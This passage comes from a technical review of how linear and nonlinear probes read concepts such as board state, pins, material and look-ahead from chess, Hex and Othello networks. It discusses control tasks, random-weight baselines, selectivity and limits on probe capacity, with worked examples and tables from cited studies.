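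Karvonen used mine-or-yours labels, but this choice could not have mattered much because separate sets of probes handled White's moves and Black's moves. Within each set, "mine" always means the same colour, so relabelling the pieces as white and black would change only the names of the labels. The split removes the exclusive or by fixing whose turn it is for each probe.

Karvonen also probed for player strength, a concept that no rule can compute from the board. Linear probes classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy on the larger trained network and 69.3% on its random copy. An earlier version of the task was to predict White's exact rating. The average error was 150 points on the trained network and 215 on a random one. The 150-point error is less impressive than it may seem, because most players in the data had ratings between 1550 and 1900 and even a poor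 predictor could not be far off.

### Black-or-white labels in newer chess models

Mine-or-yours labels are not necessary in every game. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks with 12 layers each, using a notation that gives the start and end squares of a move, such as "g1f3". Their linear probes read the last layer and labelled pieces as black or white, regardless of whose turn it was. The table covers the six networks trained only to predict the next token. "Piece accuracy" excludes empty squares that the probe correctly labels empty.

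| Training games | Accuracy | Piece accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 2 million random | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 10 million random | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 500,000 high-quality human | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 8 million by the Stockfish engine | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 16 million human | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The accuracy for the largest set of human games is far above the 75% that Karvonen found with random weights, though the two studies used different notation and labels. Piece accuracy is more informative than overall accuracy because the probes favoured the answer "empty". Late in the game, they became worse at locating pieces, but their overall accuracy stayed high because most squares were empty. Some of the other networks reached an accuracy of 1.00, but Balogh and Jelasity had trained these together with the probe, so the result does not show what a probe can read from a network after ordinary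 training.

Two differences between the games may explain why these labels work better in chess. Chess pieces never change colour, so a network can track a white knight without updating its owner. A piece's square is also a better predictor of its colour, since a piece on a2 is nearly always white. Even a probe that could read only "mine" and "yours" would therefore predict many colours correctly. This second effect should be weakest in the centre of the board, so scores for each square would help separate the two effects.

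Researchers are also beginning to explain how such networks compute the board. *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei, 2025) proposes an algorithm for a network trained on game records. Tracing a computation this way gives stronger evidence than a probe score because it shows where the answer comes from.

### A move two turns ahead in Leela

Leela Chess Zero receives the board as input, so decoding piece locations from its activations would not show that it had learned to compute them. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), tested for the player's move after next, which is much harder to read from the input. They used Leela's network without its usual search. The network had 15 layers and 109 million parameters, with a separate list of activations for each square.

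In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate. The probe has to find h4 while the knight has yet to move. It receives the target square of the first move, t₁, which is g6 here, and gives every square y a probability of being the target of the third:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of (U h_y) · (V h_t₁)

Here h_y is the list of activations at square y, U and V are fitted matrices, and softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The probe is called bilinear because each score is linear in one square's activations when the other's are held fixed. Jenner and colleagues modelled it on one of Leela's attention heads, which often moves information from the target square of the third move to that of the first. A second probe of the same form finds the square the piece comes from.

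Probe accuracy for the third move's target square mostly rises from layer to layer and peaks at 92% after layer 12. Most of that accuracy depends on training, since probes on a randomly initialised copy of Leela reach only 15%. Picking one of the 64 squares at random would be right 1.6% of the time, so the untrained network and the probe together still exploit some regularities. They might, for example, favour squares near the enemy king.

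The comparison covers only a narrow selection of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, and kept only those that Leela itself solved. This left 22,500, or 2.5%. They excluded easier puzzles because Leela might solve them without looking ahead, and puzzles Leela failed because it is unclear which future move to look for when Leela gets the first move wrong.

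Counting only the puzzles that Leela solves can raise the probe's score considerably. Suppose that Leela finds the full winning line in 40 of 100 hard puzzles and solves 38 of those, plus 4 others where it doesn't find the line. A probe that succeeds exactly when Leela has found the line would be right in 40% of all the puzzles but in 38 of the 42 solved ones, or 90%. The untrained network gets no similar help, because nobody selects puzzles that it solves. The 92% is therefore an estimate for hard puzzles that Leela solves, not for chess positions in general.

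The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece there. The study's results were weaker for puzzles in which the two squares differed, so a more typical mixture would probably give weaker results overall.

Leela's developers have since built larger networks. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) connects one with 240 million parameters to a language model, which can use Leela's earlier layers as well as its last. The 2024 probe results may not carry over to this newer network, and testing whether they do would require training new probes on both the network and an untrained copy of it.

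*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) uses several baselines to test whether a linear probe can tell when a piece is pinned to its king. The network is a chess transformer with 270 million parameters that plays without search. The probe did much better on the trained network than on the piece planes or an untrained network, and it far outperformed a probe fitted to random labels.

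## Control tasks with meaningless labels or rearranged boards

The usefulness of a comparison with random labels depends on how the researcher assigns them. A probe can predict a random label in the test data better than chance only if the labelled item also appeared in the training data. Control tasks work well in language research because words recur often, but chess positions rarely do, so controls for games need a different design.

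### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a successful probe finds grammar in a language model's activations or learns the task itself. They probed ELMo, a model that turns each word in a sentence into a list of numbers that depends on both the word and its context. The real task was to give every word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word occurred. If they drew the adverb tag for "dog", every "dog" in the training and test sentences was labeled an adverb.

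A control task of this type must meet two requirements:

- Structure: the label is a fixed function of the word, so a probe can learn it in training and use it on new sentences.
- Randomness: each word's label is an independent draw, so neither grammar nor the labels of other words help to predict it.

Hewitt and Liang drew the control task's tags at roughly the frequencies of the real tags, so that guessing would work about equally well in both tasks. The best possible accuracy on the control task is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus the share that are new but guessed correctly. If 95% of the test words occur in training and guesses are right 12% of the time, the best possible accuracy is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.12, or 95.6%.

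| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the probe with one hidden layer also gets 92.8% of the meaningless control tags right, so its 97.3% on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe's 97.2% is better evidence, although it also learned enough random tags to reach 71.2% on the control.

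Selectivity can also be negative. In another task, the probe had to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, and the control gave each vocabulary word a random rule: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word of the sentence. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. The control was easier, so the negative score doesn't mean that ELMo fails to encode grammar. Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same pair of tasks.

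### A random label for every position

The random-target control in the AlphaZero study has randomness but no structure. McGrath and colleagues drew each position's label from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They had removed duplicates, so no test position had appeared in training, and recurring items therefore add nothing to the ceiling.

A short calculation gives the score to expect. Let u be the random label of a test position and g the probe's prediction. The training data contain no information about u, so u and g are independent, and the average squared error is

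E(u − g)² = 1 + E(g²)

The labels have a variance of 1, which makes the expected r² about −E(g²). No probe can do better than zero, except by luck.

| Probe | Expected r² on new positions | r² on its own training positions |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the mean | 0 | 0 |
| Unpenalised linear fit to 16,384 activations | about −0.2 | about 0.16 |
| Copies the label of the most similar training position | about −1 | 1 |

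The figures for the linear fit assume 100,000 training positions and normally distributed activations. The probe that memorises everything scores worst on new positions, and the probe that learns nothing scores best. A penalty on the weights pushes the probe towards predicting the mean, so the zero scores that McGrath and colleagues found are expected.

They meant the control to show that their probes weren't merely separating arbitrary points. But a probe can do that only on its training data, as the right-hand column shows. A score on the training positions would have measured this ability, but a score on new positions doesn't, because it is near zero or below for both weak and powerful probes.

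Passing this control also doesn't show how easily a probe can read the concept from the input. With no network involved, a probe on the board encoding gets an r² of 1 for one side's material and 0 for the random target, which is the largest possible difference.

The control can detect some mistakes in the data. If a tenth of the test positions were also in the training set with the same labels, a probe that memorised those and predicted the mean elsewhere would reach an r² of 0.1. A score of zero is some reassurance that the sets don't overlap in this way, at least for probes with enough capacity to memorise the repeated positions.

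Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. This description fits the AlphaZero control but omits the structure that made the control for words informative. Belinkov had already noted that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. Chess has the same difficulty because a given piece on a given square recurs across many games, while complete positions seldom recur after the opening.

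### Permuted boards in Hex

A researcher can also keep the real labels and make the boards meaningless. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, did this for Hex, in which two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, each trying to build a chain between their own two sides of the board. Pieces never move or leave the board. The main network had eight fully connected layers of 512 units, and another researcher had trained it on a 9 by 9 board with AlphaZero's method.

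The study probed for nine concepts, most of them patterns that Hex players learn as beginners. In a bridge, for example, two pieces of the same colour have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other, so the pieces are certain to connect.

For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards, about 2,000 for training and 500 for testing. They moved the pattern to different places on an empty board and added random enemy pieces. For boards without the concept, they matched these statistics but put the pattern's pieces on random cells. Each concept had a "short-term" version, in which the pattern was also connected to the player's two sides so that using it won the game at once, and a "long-term" version without those connections.

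To build the control, the researchers moved the contents of each cell to another randomly chosen cell, using the same mapping for every board. A piece on cell 12 might always move to cell 57, and a piece on cell 13 to cell 4. The permuted boards hold the same information as the originals, but the pieces of a bridge are no longer next to the cells that connect them. The researchers passed these boards through the network, trained new probes to predict the original labels, and subtracted the accuracy of these probes from the accuracy on the original boards.

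Selectivity was high for short-term concepts and slightly lower for long-term ones. Two concepts about cells that are not worth filling had lower scores than the others. Probes were most accurate in the last layers for short-term concepts and in the middle layers for long-term ones. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term concepts may need more layers because they depend on more of the board, or may be represented closer to the output because they directly determine the next move.

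These layer results use only probe accuracy. The selectivity scores come from whichever layer had the highest test accuracy, which slightly favours layers that scored high by chance. With 500 test boards, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nearly two percentage points, so small differences between concepts could easily be due to chance.

Two ladder concepts were an exception. A ladder is a sequence of forced moves along the edge of the board, and probes detected these patterns easily on both real and permuted boards, so selectivity was low. Lovering and colleagues suggest that this is because fewer arrangements are possible along the edge. A pattern four cells wide and two high fits in 48 places on a 9 by 9 board, but in only six if it has to touch the bottom edge. If half of the 2,000 training boards contain the pattern, there are about 167 examples of each place along the edge,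 compared with about 21 of each place on the whole board. With 167 examples of each arrangement, a probe can learn them separately, even after a permutation.

In separate tests, the agent had to use a pattern correctly or lose. By the end of training, it could win with every connection pattern, including those for ladders, so low selectivity doesn't show that the network had failed to learn about ladders.

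### What a permutation leaves unchanged

The design of the control makes selectivity at layer 0 zero for every concept, apart from small differences in fitting. A linear probe on the raw board receives the same numbers in a different order after the permutation, and it can reorder its weights to match, so its accuracy stays the same.

The same is true on average for an untrained fully connected network. If the first-layer weights are drawn independently from one distribution, reordering the inputs is equivalent to drawing the same weights in a different order, which is just as likely. Real and permuted boards therefore give the probe equally useful activations on average. Any positive selectivity in the Hex network beyond chance must come from training.

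Lovering and colleagues also compared the first-layer weights attached to different cells. Late in training, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always true neighbours on the board. This is direct evidence that training had taught the network which cells touch, and permuting the cells makes that knowledge useless.

Convolutional networks such as AlphaZero's are different, because they combine neighbouring squares before any training. A permutation moves a pawn away from the piece it attacks, so even random convolutions should make such an attack easier to read on real boards than on permuted ones. To isolate the effect of training, a researcher would have to subtract the untrained network's selectivity:

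effect of training = (trained, real − trained, permuted) − (untrained, real − untrained, permuted)

In a fully connected network, the second bracket is zero on average.

Material shows what this control can't test. Suppose that a permutation π moves the contents of each square s to the square π(s), in every plane. Each plane still contains the same number of ones:

Σₛ x(p, π(s)) = Σₛ x(p, s)

The weights 9, 5, 3, 3 and 1 therefore give the correct material on both boards, so the r² from the input is 1 in each case and selectivity is zero. Selectivity should also be near zero in any later layer that preserves the piece counts of both kinds of board. A network could represent material in a single activation and use it in every evaluation without scoring any higher on selectivity.

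The permutation matters for a pin because it can move the pieces out of line. In the opening example, it might move White's rook from e1 to b6, the black knight from e5 to h2 and the black king from e8 to c3. The knight is still labelled as pinned, but what the network has learned about files would not help a probe detect the pin. The control therefore tests whether a probe's success depends on spatial structure.

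A probe may also score poorly on permuted chess boards because they are unlike the positions the network was trained on. They may have pawns on the first rank and kings on adjacent squares, and the network may produce erratic activations for them. The probe could then do badly even on concepts that do not depend on spatial structure, such as material. If the score for material also drops sharply on permuted boards, the control is measuring the effect of unfamiliar input on the network as well as the loss of structure.

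Positive selectivity also doesn't show that the probe detects exactly the intended pattern. On Hex boards with a bridge, two pieces of one colour stand close together, while on the comparison boards those pieces are scattered. A probe that detected only nearby pieces would do well on real boards and badly on permuted ones. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study that uses probes to detect whether test questions were in a language model's training data, has a similar problem because its labels also come from two differently assembled sets. It requires a control with random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the sets. For Hex, such a classifier could count neighbouring or nearly neighbouring pieces. A researcher could also make the comparison boards harder by keeping both pieces of the bridge and placing an enemy piece on one of the two cells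 between them.

### Random values for pieces on squares

Chess positions seldom recur, but their parts do, and a researcher can attach random labels to those. Take a piece of a given type and side on a given square, such as the mover's rook on e1. There are 736 such combinations, since pawns can stand on only 48 squares. Draw a random value v for each, and label every position with the sum of the values of the pieces on the board:

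c = Σₚ Σₛ [v(p, s) · x(p, s) + v′(p, s) · y(p, s)]

Here v′ holds the values for the opponent's pieces. If the mover's king on g1 has the value 0.4, the mover's rook on e1 has −1.1 and the opponent's king on d8 has 0.9, a position with only these three pieces has the label 0.2.

This control meets both of Hewitt and Liang's requirements. The values are random and unrelated to chess, but they stay the same across positions, so a probe can learn them and apply them to new positions.

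A linear probe on the input solves the task exactly by using the random values as its weights. Its r² is 1, the same as for material, so the selectivity of material at the input is again zero. If mobility had an r² of 0.5 there, its selectivity would be −0.5. These numbers result from the encoding, which lists the pieces separately, so even the simplest probe can learn a random weighted sum of them. A control score of 1 therefore doesn't prove that the probe is too powerful.

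The control is more useful for judging the layers of a network. If a probe reads material and the random sum equally well from a layer, it may only be adding up piece locations. If it reads material much better, the layer makes material easier to read than other sums of the same pieces.

The AlphaZero study's penalty on absolute weights makes this comparison quite revealing. Suppose, as before, that the material difference has a variance of 4, and scale the random values so that their sum has the same variance. If the variances of the piece inputs add up to 12, the random values need a standard deviation of about 0.58, and their absolute values add up to about 340. The exact readout of the material difference needs 2,656. Putting these totals into the formula for uniformly shrunken weights gives:

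| Label, read from the input | r² at λ = 0.003 | r² at λ = 0.006 | r² at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material difference | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Random piece-square sum | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

With this penalty, a meaningless sum would be far easier to read from the board than the material difference. Unlike the usual piece values, random values don't cancel when the players trade pieces of the same type. If training made material easier to read than the random sum, that would be better evidence of a change in the network than the rise in the material score alone.

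Concepts that depend on combinations of pieces need a control task that also depends on them. A researcher could assign a random yes or no label to each of the 3,612 legal pairs of squares for the two kings. A linear probe on the input can use each king's square separately, but it can't represent most of the arbitrary combinations. A nonlinear probe could memorise the labels of the pairs that recur constantly, and its score would show how much it can learn about combinations by itself.

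### Whether a network can encode meaningless labels

*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) objects to control tasks because two baselines disagreed. Its method replaces the usual probe with a prompt. It appends the word being tagged to the sentence, adds a fitted prefix, and has the language model GPT-2 predict the tag. The paper compares this method with two ordinary probes. On the random copy of GPT-2, always choosing the most common tag gives 12.6% on the real task and 6.6% on the control.

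| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, control | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Nonlinear probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting barely beats constant guessing on random weights, which suggests that it learns little by itself. Yet on the trained model it has the highest control accuracy and therefore the lowest selectivity, 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan traced this contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can contribute to accuracy on random labels. They argued that, under this assumption, control accuracy should stay the same when a random model replaces the trained one, but it fell for all three methods.

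The results are sound, but they do not mean that GPT-2 contained the random tags, which the researchers drew after its training. What the model contributes is the identity of each word in a form that makes the tags easy to learn. The probe has to supply the mapping from words to tags, and its success depends on both. Hewitt and Liang compared probes to craftspeople, whose work depends on their materials as well as their skill, and they measured the effect of the materials themselves:

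| Activations | Linear probe, real tags | Linear probe, control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

In Hewitt and Liang's experiment with ELMo, the untrained layers have the highest control score, whereas random weights lowered the score in GPT-2. This is probably because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while the GPT-2 study randomised every parameter.

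The control scores in the table also suggest an effect of training that the untrained-network baseline alone would mostly miss. A probe on ELMo's second layer beats probes on the untrained layers by only 0.3 points on the real tags, but it is worse at identifying individual words, so it probably relies less on memorised words and more on grammatical information. Hewitt and Liang reasonably draw this conclusion, although the control scores alone can't show which information the probe used on the real task.

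Studies of game-playing networks should report the concept score and the control score as well as their difference. Suppose a concept has an r² of 0.80 at both layer 5 and layer 15, while the score for random piece-square values falls from 0.90 to 0.60. Selectivity rises from −0.10 to 0.20 only because the piece locations have become harder to read, even though the concept is no easier to read.

### Controls for the phase of the game

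A probe can also succeed by recognising how far a game has progressed, even when the data set has equal numbers of yes and no answers. Passed pawns, which no opposing pawn can stop, are more common in endgames than in openings. Suppose that half the positions in a data set are early, and 20% of those have a passed pawn, while 80% of the late positions do. Yes and no are then equally common overall, but a probe that always answers "no" for early positions and "yes" for late ones is right 80% of the time without using the arrangement of the pawns. That is a score of 0.6 on the scale that McGrath and colleagues use.

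Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) faced the same problem in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a study of language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They copied the activations from each point in the written reasoning into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then used linear probes to predict this outcome from the activations. Activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well just by estimating how far into the reasoning each activation came from.

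One control, called "origin", gives each position in the reasoning a fixed random label that stays the same for all questions in a task. The other, called "within-position", shuffles the real labels among questions at the same position. This preserves the success rate at each position but removes any connection between a label and its question. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, averaged over 25 tasks, and guessing gives 0.5.

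| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Position alone therefore explains only a small part of the probes' success. The real probe beat the within-position control on every task in both models. On one task for Qwen, however, the margin was only 0.042, and the origin control scored higher than the real probe.

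A within-phase control for chess could use the number of pieces left on the board in place of the position in the reasoning. A researcher would group board positions by piece count and shuffle the concept's values within each group, separately for the training and test sets. In the passed-pawn example, the shuffled labels are still 20% yes early in the game and 80% yes late, so a control probe that detects the phase scores 80%. If the real probe scores 90%, only the extra 10 points reflect information about individual positions beyond the phase.

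The origin control would give each piece count a fixed random label. It is less informative for a linear probe on the board encoding, which can compute the piece count but can't fit labels that vary randomly from one count to the next. A low score therefore wouldn't show whether the probe was using a simple trend, such as passed pawns becoming more common as pieces leave the board. The within-phase control preserves that trend.

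When the task is to locate pieces, those still on their starting squares can also inflate the score. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites an example from the sparse-autoencoder study of chess by Karvonen and colleagues. When the board reconstruction score included these pieces, it was 0.52 at layer 1, where probes find little information about the board. A simple remedy is to score only the squares whose contents have changed since the start of the game.

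Consecutive positions from one game are also a problem because they are so similar. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gave each example the complete label sequence of another example. Its control probes did no better than guessing from the place in the sequence, while the real probes were nearly perfect on most tasks. The chess equivalent would give each game the passed-pawn labels of another game, move by move. This would preserve how the labels typically change over a game and the tendency of a passed pawn to stay on the board for many moves.

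Such a control could also reveal a leak that would not show up with fresh random labels. If positions from the same game are in both the training and test sets, a powerful probe might recognise the game from its pawn structure and reuse the label. McGrath and colleagues sampled individual positions, not whole games. With 100,000 training positions from 100,000 games, a test position has on average about one training position from the same game. This overlap probably matters little for a sparse linear probe, but it could help a probe with more capacity. Mehrafarin and Konstas avoided the problem by keeping all activations from a question in the same part of the data, and chess researchers can similarly split their data by game.

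## Limiting what the probe can compute by itself

Researchers disagree about how much capacity a probe should have, because a probe with a lot of capacity can learn to compute the concept by itself and one with very little can miss information that the activations contain. The dispute began in language research, and Barez and colleagues still discuss concerns about probe complexity in their 2026 survey.

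### The argument for simple probes and the reply

Karvonen applies the argument for simple probes to chess, reasoning that a linear probe has little capacity and that the board is not a linear function of the game record the network receives. If a linear probe can still read the board from the activations, the network must have put the board into a form that a weighted sum can use. McGrath and colleagues also chose linear probes because they wanted to capture structure in AlphaZero's activations and feared that a stronger probe would learn complex relationships of its own.

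The argument shows that the network computed something, but not that it learned to do so, because random layers can also make a concept linearly decodable. The second premise is false for concepts such as material balance, which is already a weighted sum of AlphaZero's input.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from a different goal. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between the activations Z and the concept C:

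I(C; Z) = H(C) − H(C | Z)

H(C) is the uncertainty about the concept, in bits, before seeing the activations, and H(C | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can measure the remaining uncertainty directly, but every probe gives an upper limit for it. If q(c | z) is the probability that the probe gives to the right answer, then

H(C | Z) ≤ average of −log₂ q(c | z)

The right-hand side is the probe's cross-entropy on new positions. If half the positions contain a pin, H(C) is 1 bit. A linear probe with a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits then shows that the layer holds at least 0.4 bits about the pin, and a deeper probe with a cross-entropy of 0.1 bits shows that it holds at least 0.9. A stronger probe brings the estimate closer to the true value and, apart from sampling error, cannot make it too high. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best probe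 they can train. They see no difference between the probe learning the task and the activations encoding the answer.

For an engine concept such as a pin, we know in advance that the board encoding holds all the information about whether the concept is present, and so does every layer that gives different activations to different positions. A perfect probe would therefore score the same on AlphaZero, on an untrained copy and on the raw board. Pimentel and colleagues prove the equivalent result for BERT, whose activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. They accept that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about BERT. They suggest studying how easily a probe can extract the information, but do not define ease of extraction.

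Their experiments show that even strong probes partly measure ease of extraction. For each estimate, they trained 50 deep probes and kept the best. BERT gave more information about parts of speech than fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in only five of eleven languages. In Basque it gave 0.06 bits less. The true amount cannot be lower for BERT, because its activations also determine which word they belong to. The probes had too few examples to recover everything, so the training data limits what a probe can extract even when the researcher doesn't limit the probe itself.

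Pimentel and colleagues also prefer to degrade the activations, as the fastText comparison does, instead of making the labels meaningless. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two controls are equivalent as long as they are random. The main remaining disagreement is then about how strong the probe should be.

### Form, rank, penalties and examples

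The most obvious way to limit a probe is to choose a simple form. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) compared three forms: a linear probe, a neural network with hidden layers of 100 and 10 units, and a set of decision trees. On a layer with 32 activations, the linear probe fits 33 parameters and the neural network fits about 4,300.

A researcher can also limit a linear probe's rank, the number of independent directions in the activations that its outputs can use. A linear probe for Othello has 192 outputs, one for each of the three possible contents of each of the 64 squares, and each output has 512 weights. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found that limiting such a probe to rank 80 lowered its accuracy from 99% to 85%, and that it needed rank 120 to reach 99% again. They then built a probe that learns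 one vector for each square and one for each possible content, and combines the two. This probe reached 99% with 56,582 adjustable numbers, about as many as the rank-80 probe has.

Part of that difference may come from the procedure, since Lee and colleagues truncated a finished probe, and one fitted at rank 80 from the start might do better. Still, the result suggests that the number of parameters is a poor measure of capacity when probes differ in how well their form suits the board. The factored probe also reached 99% accuracy on artificial activations, made by adding up one random vector for each square and its contents, so its accuracy doesn't show how Othello-GPT arranges the squares. The fitted vectors are more informative, because row and column distances explained 54% of the variation in similarity between square vectors for Othello-GPT, compared with 24% for the artificial activations.

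Penalties limit the weights without changing the probe's form. If 100 activations are identical copies of a concept, the probe can use one copy with a weight of 1 or all of them with weights of 0.01. The absolute weights add up to 1 either way, so the L1 penalty is the same. The squared weights add up to 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so an L2 penalty strongly favours spreading the weight. L2 therefore suits signals with many copies, while L1 is more useful for finding a few activations that are enough to predict the concept.

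### How many positions a linear probe can memorise

The number of examples matters because any classifier can fit arbitrary labels when there are few enough examples. Thomas Cover's counting theorem gives the limit for linear classifiers.

Let S(N, d) be the number of ways of labelling N positions "yes" or "no" that a linear classifier with d adjustable numbers can produce. With n activations, d is n + 1, because the constant counts too. Assume that the positions have no special alignments, such as three points on one line in a plane. Now add a position. Every labelling that the classifier could already produce extends to the new position in at least one way. It extends in both ways only if the boundary between "yes" and "no" can pass exactly through the new position, and forcing it to do so uses up one adjustable number. Hence

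S(N + 1, d) = S(N, d) + S(N, d − 1)

A single position has two possible labels, and the rule then gives

S(N, d) = 2 · Σₖ (N − 1 choose k), for k from 0 to d − 1

The four combinations of queens from the exclusive-or example are four points in a plane, so d = 3 and S = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. There are 16 possible labellings, and the two that no line can produce are exclusive or and its opposite.

Dividing the number of labelings a linear classifier can fit by 2ᴺ gives the chance that it can fit random labels. This chance equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. It is 1 for N up to d and one half at N = 2d. When d is large, it drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within a narrow range of N around 2d.

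| Numbers the probe receives | Even chance of fitting random labels | Training positions in the study |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero layer, 16,384 | 32,770 positions | 50,363 to 100,000 |
| AlphaZero input, 7,616 | 15,234 positions | 50,363 to 100,000 |
| Hex layer, 512 | 1,026 positions | about 2,000 |

With 16,384 activations, a linear probe can almost certainly fit random labels on 32,000 positions but almost certainly not on 33,500. AlphaZero's yes-or-no probes had at least one and a half times as many positions as this limit. The true limit is probably lower, since the calculation treats all the activations as independent. The limit for a probe on the raw input is probably also lower than calculated, because several input planes repeat a single number on all 64 squares.

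A probe trained on more positions than Cover's limit can still fit many random labels. If the activations vary roughly independently, a least-squares fit to an AlphaZero layer should get about 76% of random labels right on 50,363 training positions and 67% on 100,000, but only 50% on new positions. The main protection against being misled by memorisation is therefore a separate test set, which the AlphaZero study used.

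An L1 penalty reduces the capacity much further. By the same counting, a probe that may choose any 100 of the 16,384 activations cannot fit every labelling of more than about 1,400 positions. But this limit applies only to arbitrary labels, not to concepts that a weighted sum can compute, such as material balance.

### What a sparse probe leaves unread

The sparsity penalty that prevents a probe from memorising can also make it miss information in the network. McGrath and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one AlphaZero channel is positive on the queen's square when the opponent's queen can be captured, and zero everywhere else. The sum of the channel's 64 activations is then positive exactly when the queen can be captured. But a queen is more likely to be capturable on some squares than on others, so a sparse probe may give weight only to the likelier squares and miss captures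 on the rest.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose that the queen can be captured in half the positions. In 80% of these it stands on one of 16 common squares, equally often on each, and otherwise on one of the remaining 48. The activation for a capturable queen is 1, and the probe predicts the numbers 0 and 1 with the squared error and L1 penalties that the AlphaZero study used for concepts with a range of values. Minimising the penalised error gives these scores:

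| Where the signal is | r² at λ = 0.003 | r² at λ = 0.006 | r² at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over 64 squares | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Gathered in one activation | > 0.99 | > 0.99 | > 0.99 |

At the lightest penalty, the probe predicts 0.94 for a capturable queen on a common square but only 0.28 for one on a rare square, hardly more than the 0.19 it predicts when there is no capture. An unpenalised probe would score 1. As with the material difference, the score would rise if a later layer combined the signal into one activation.

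McGrath and colleagues warn that AlphaZero's convolutional design favours such spatial signals. They also found that low-scoring concepts disproportionately involved pawns, and suggest that sparsity may penalise these concepts more because there are more pawns than any other type of piece.

A simple remedy in this example would be to sum each channel over the board before probing. The probe would then receive 256 numbers instead of 16,384 and could fit random labels on only about 514 positions, but it would still recover the queen signal exactly. It would fail on "White has a queen on d1", because the sum discards location. As in Othello, the right restriction depends on how the network stores the concept.

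### A board squeezed into 32 numbers

Pálsson and Björnsson tested a case where the information was certainly present. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on chess positions. The 768 numbers that encode the board pass through layers of 1,024, 64 and 32 units, then through layers of 64 and 1,024 units to an output of 768 numbers. After every pass through the training data, they probed the 32 numbers and the reconstruction for "White has a queen" and "White has a queen on d1".

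The decoder computes the reconstruction from the 32 numbers alone, so by the data processing inequality, any information a probe can read from the reconstruction must already be in those numbers. As training went on, probe accuracy on the reconstruction rose or stayed at 100%, but the linear probe's accuracy on the 32 numbers levelled off and then fell for both concepts. The neural-network probe's accuracy on the 32 numbers stayed much closer to the accuracy on the reconstruction.

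The finished autoencoder reconstructed its input with an accuracy of 0.9973, which means about two of the 768 entries were wrong per position, enough to put one piece on the wrong square. At most 32 entries are ones, so a blank board would score at least 0.958. The queen probes on the reconstruction are therefore better evidence than the reconstruction accuracy that the relevant information survived.

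Training did not reward the autoencoder for keeping the queen linearly decodable, because its decoder has hidden layers and can undo a nonlinear code. Pálsson and Björnsson call the experiment somewhat contrived, and AlphaZero's layers are much wider than its input. But the experiment shows that a falling linear score need not mean that a network is discarding a concept. Scores for threats and material fall in AlphaZero's later layers, and McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the network discards these concepts or stops encoding them linearly. Comparing a nonlinear probe on those layers with the same probe on the input and on an untrained network could help to decide between these explanations.

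### Usable information

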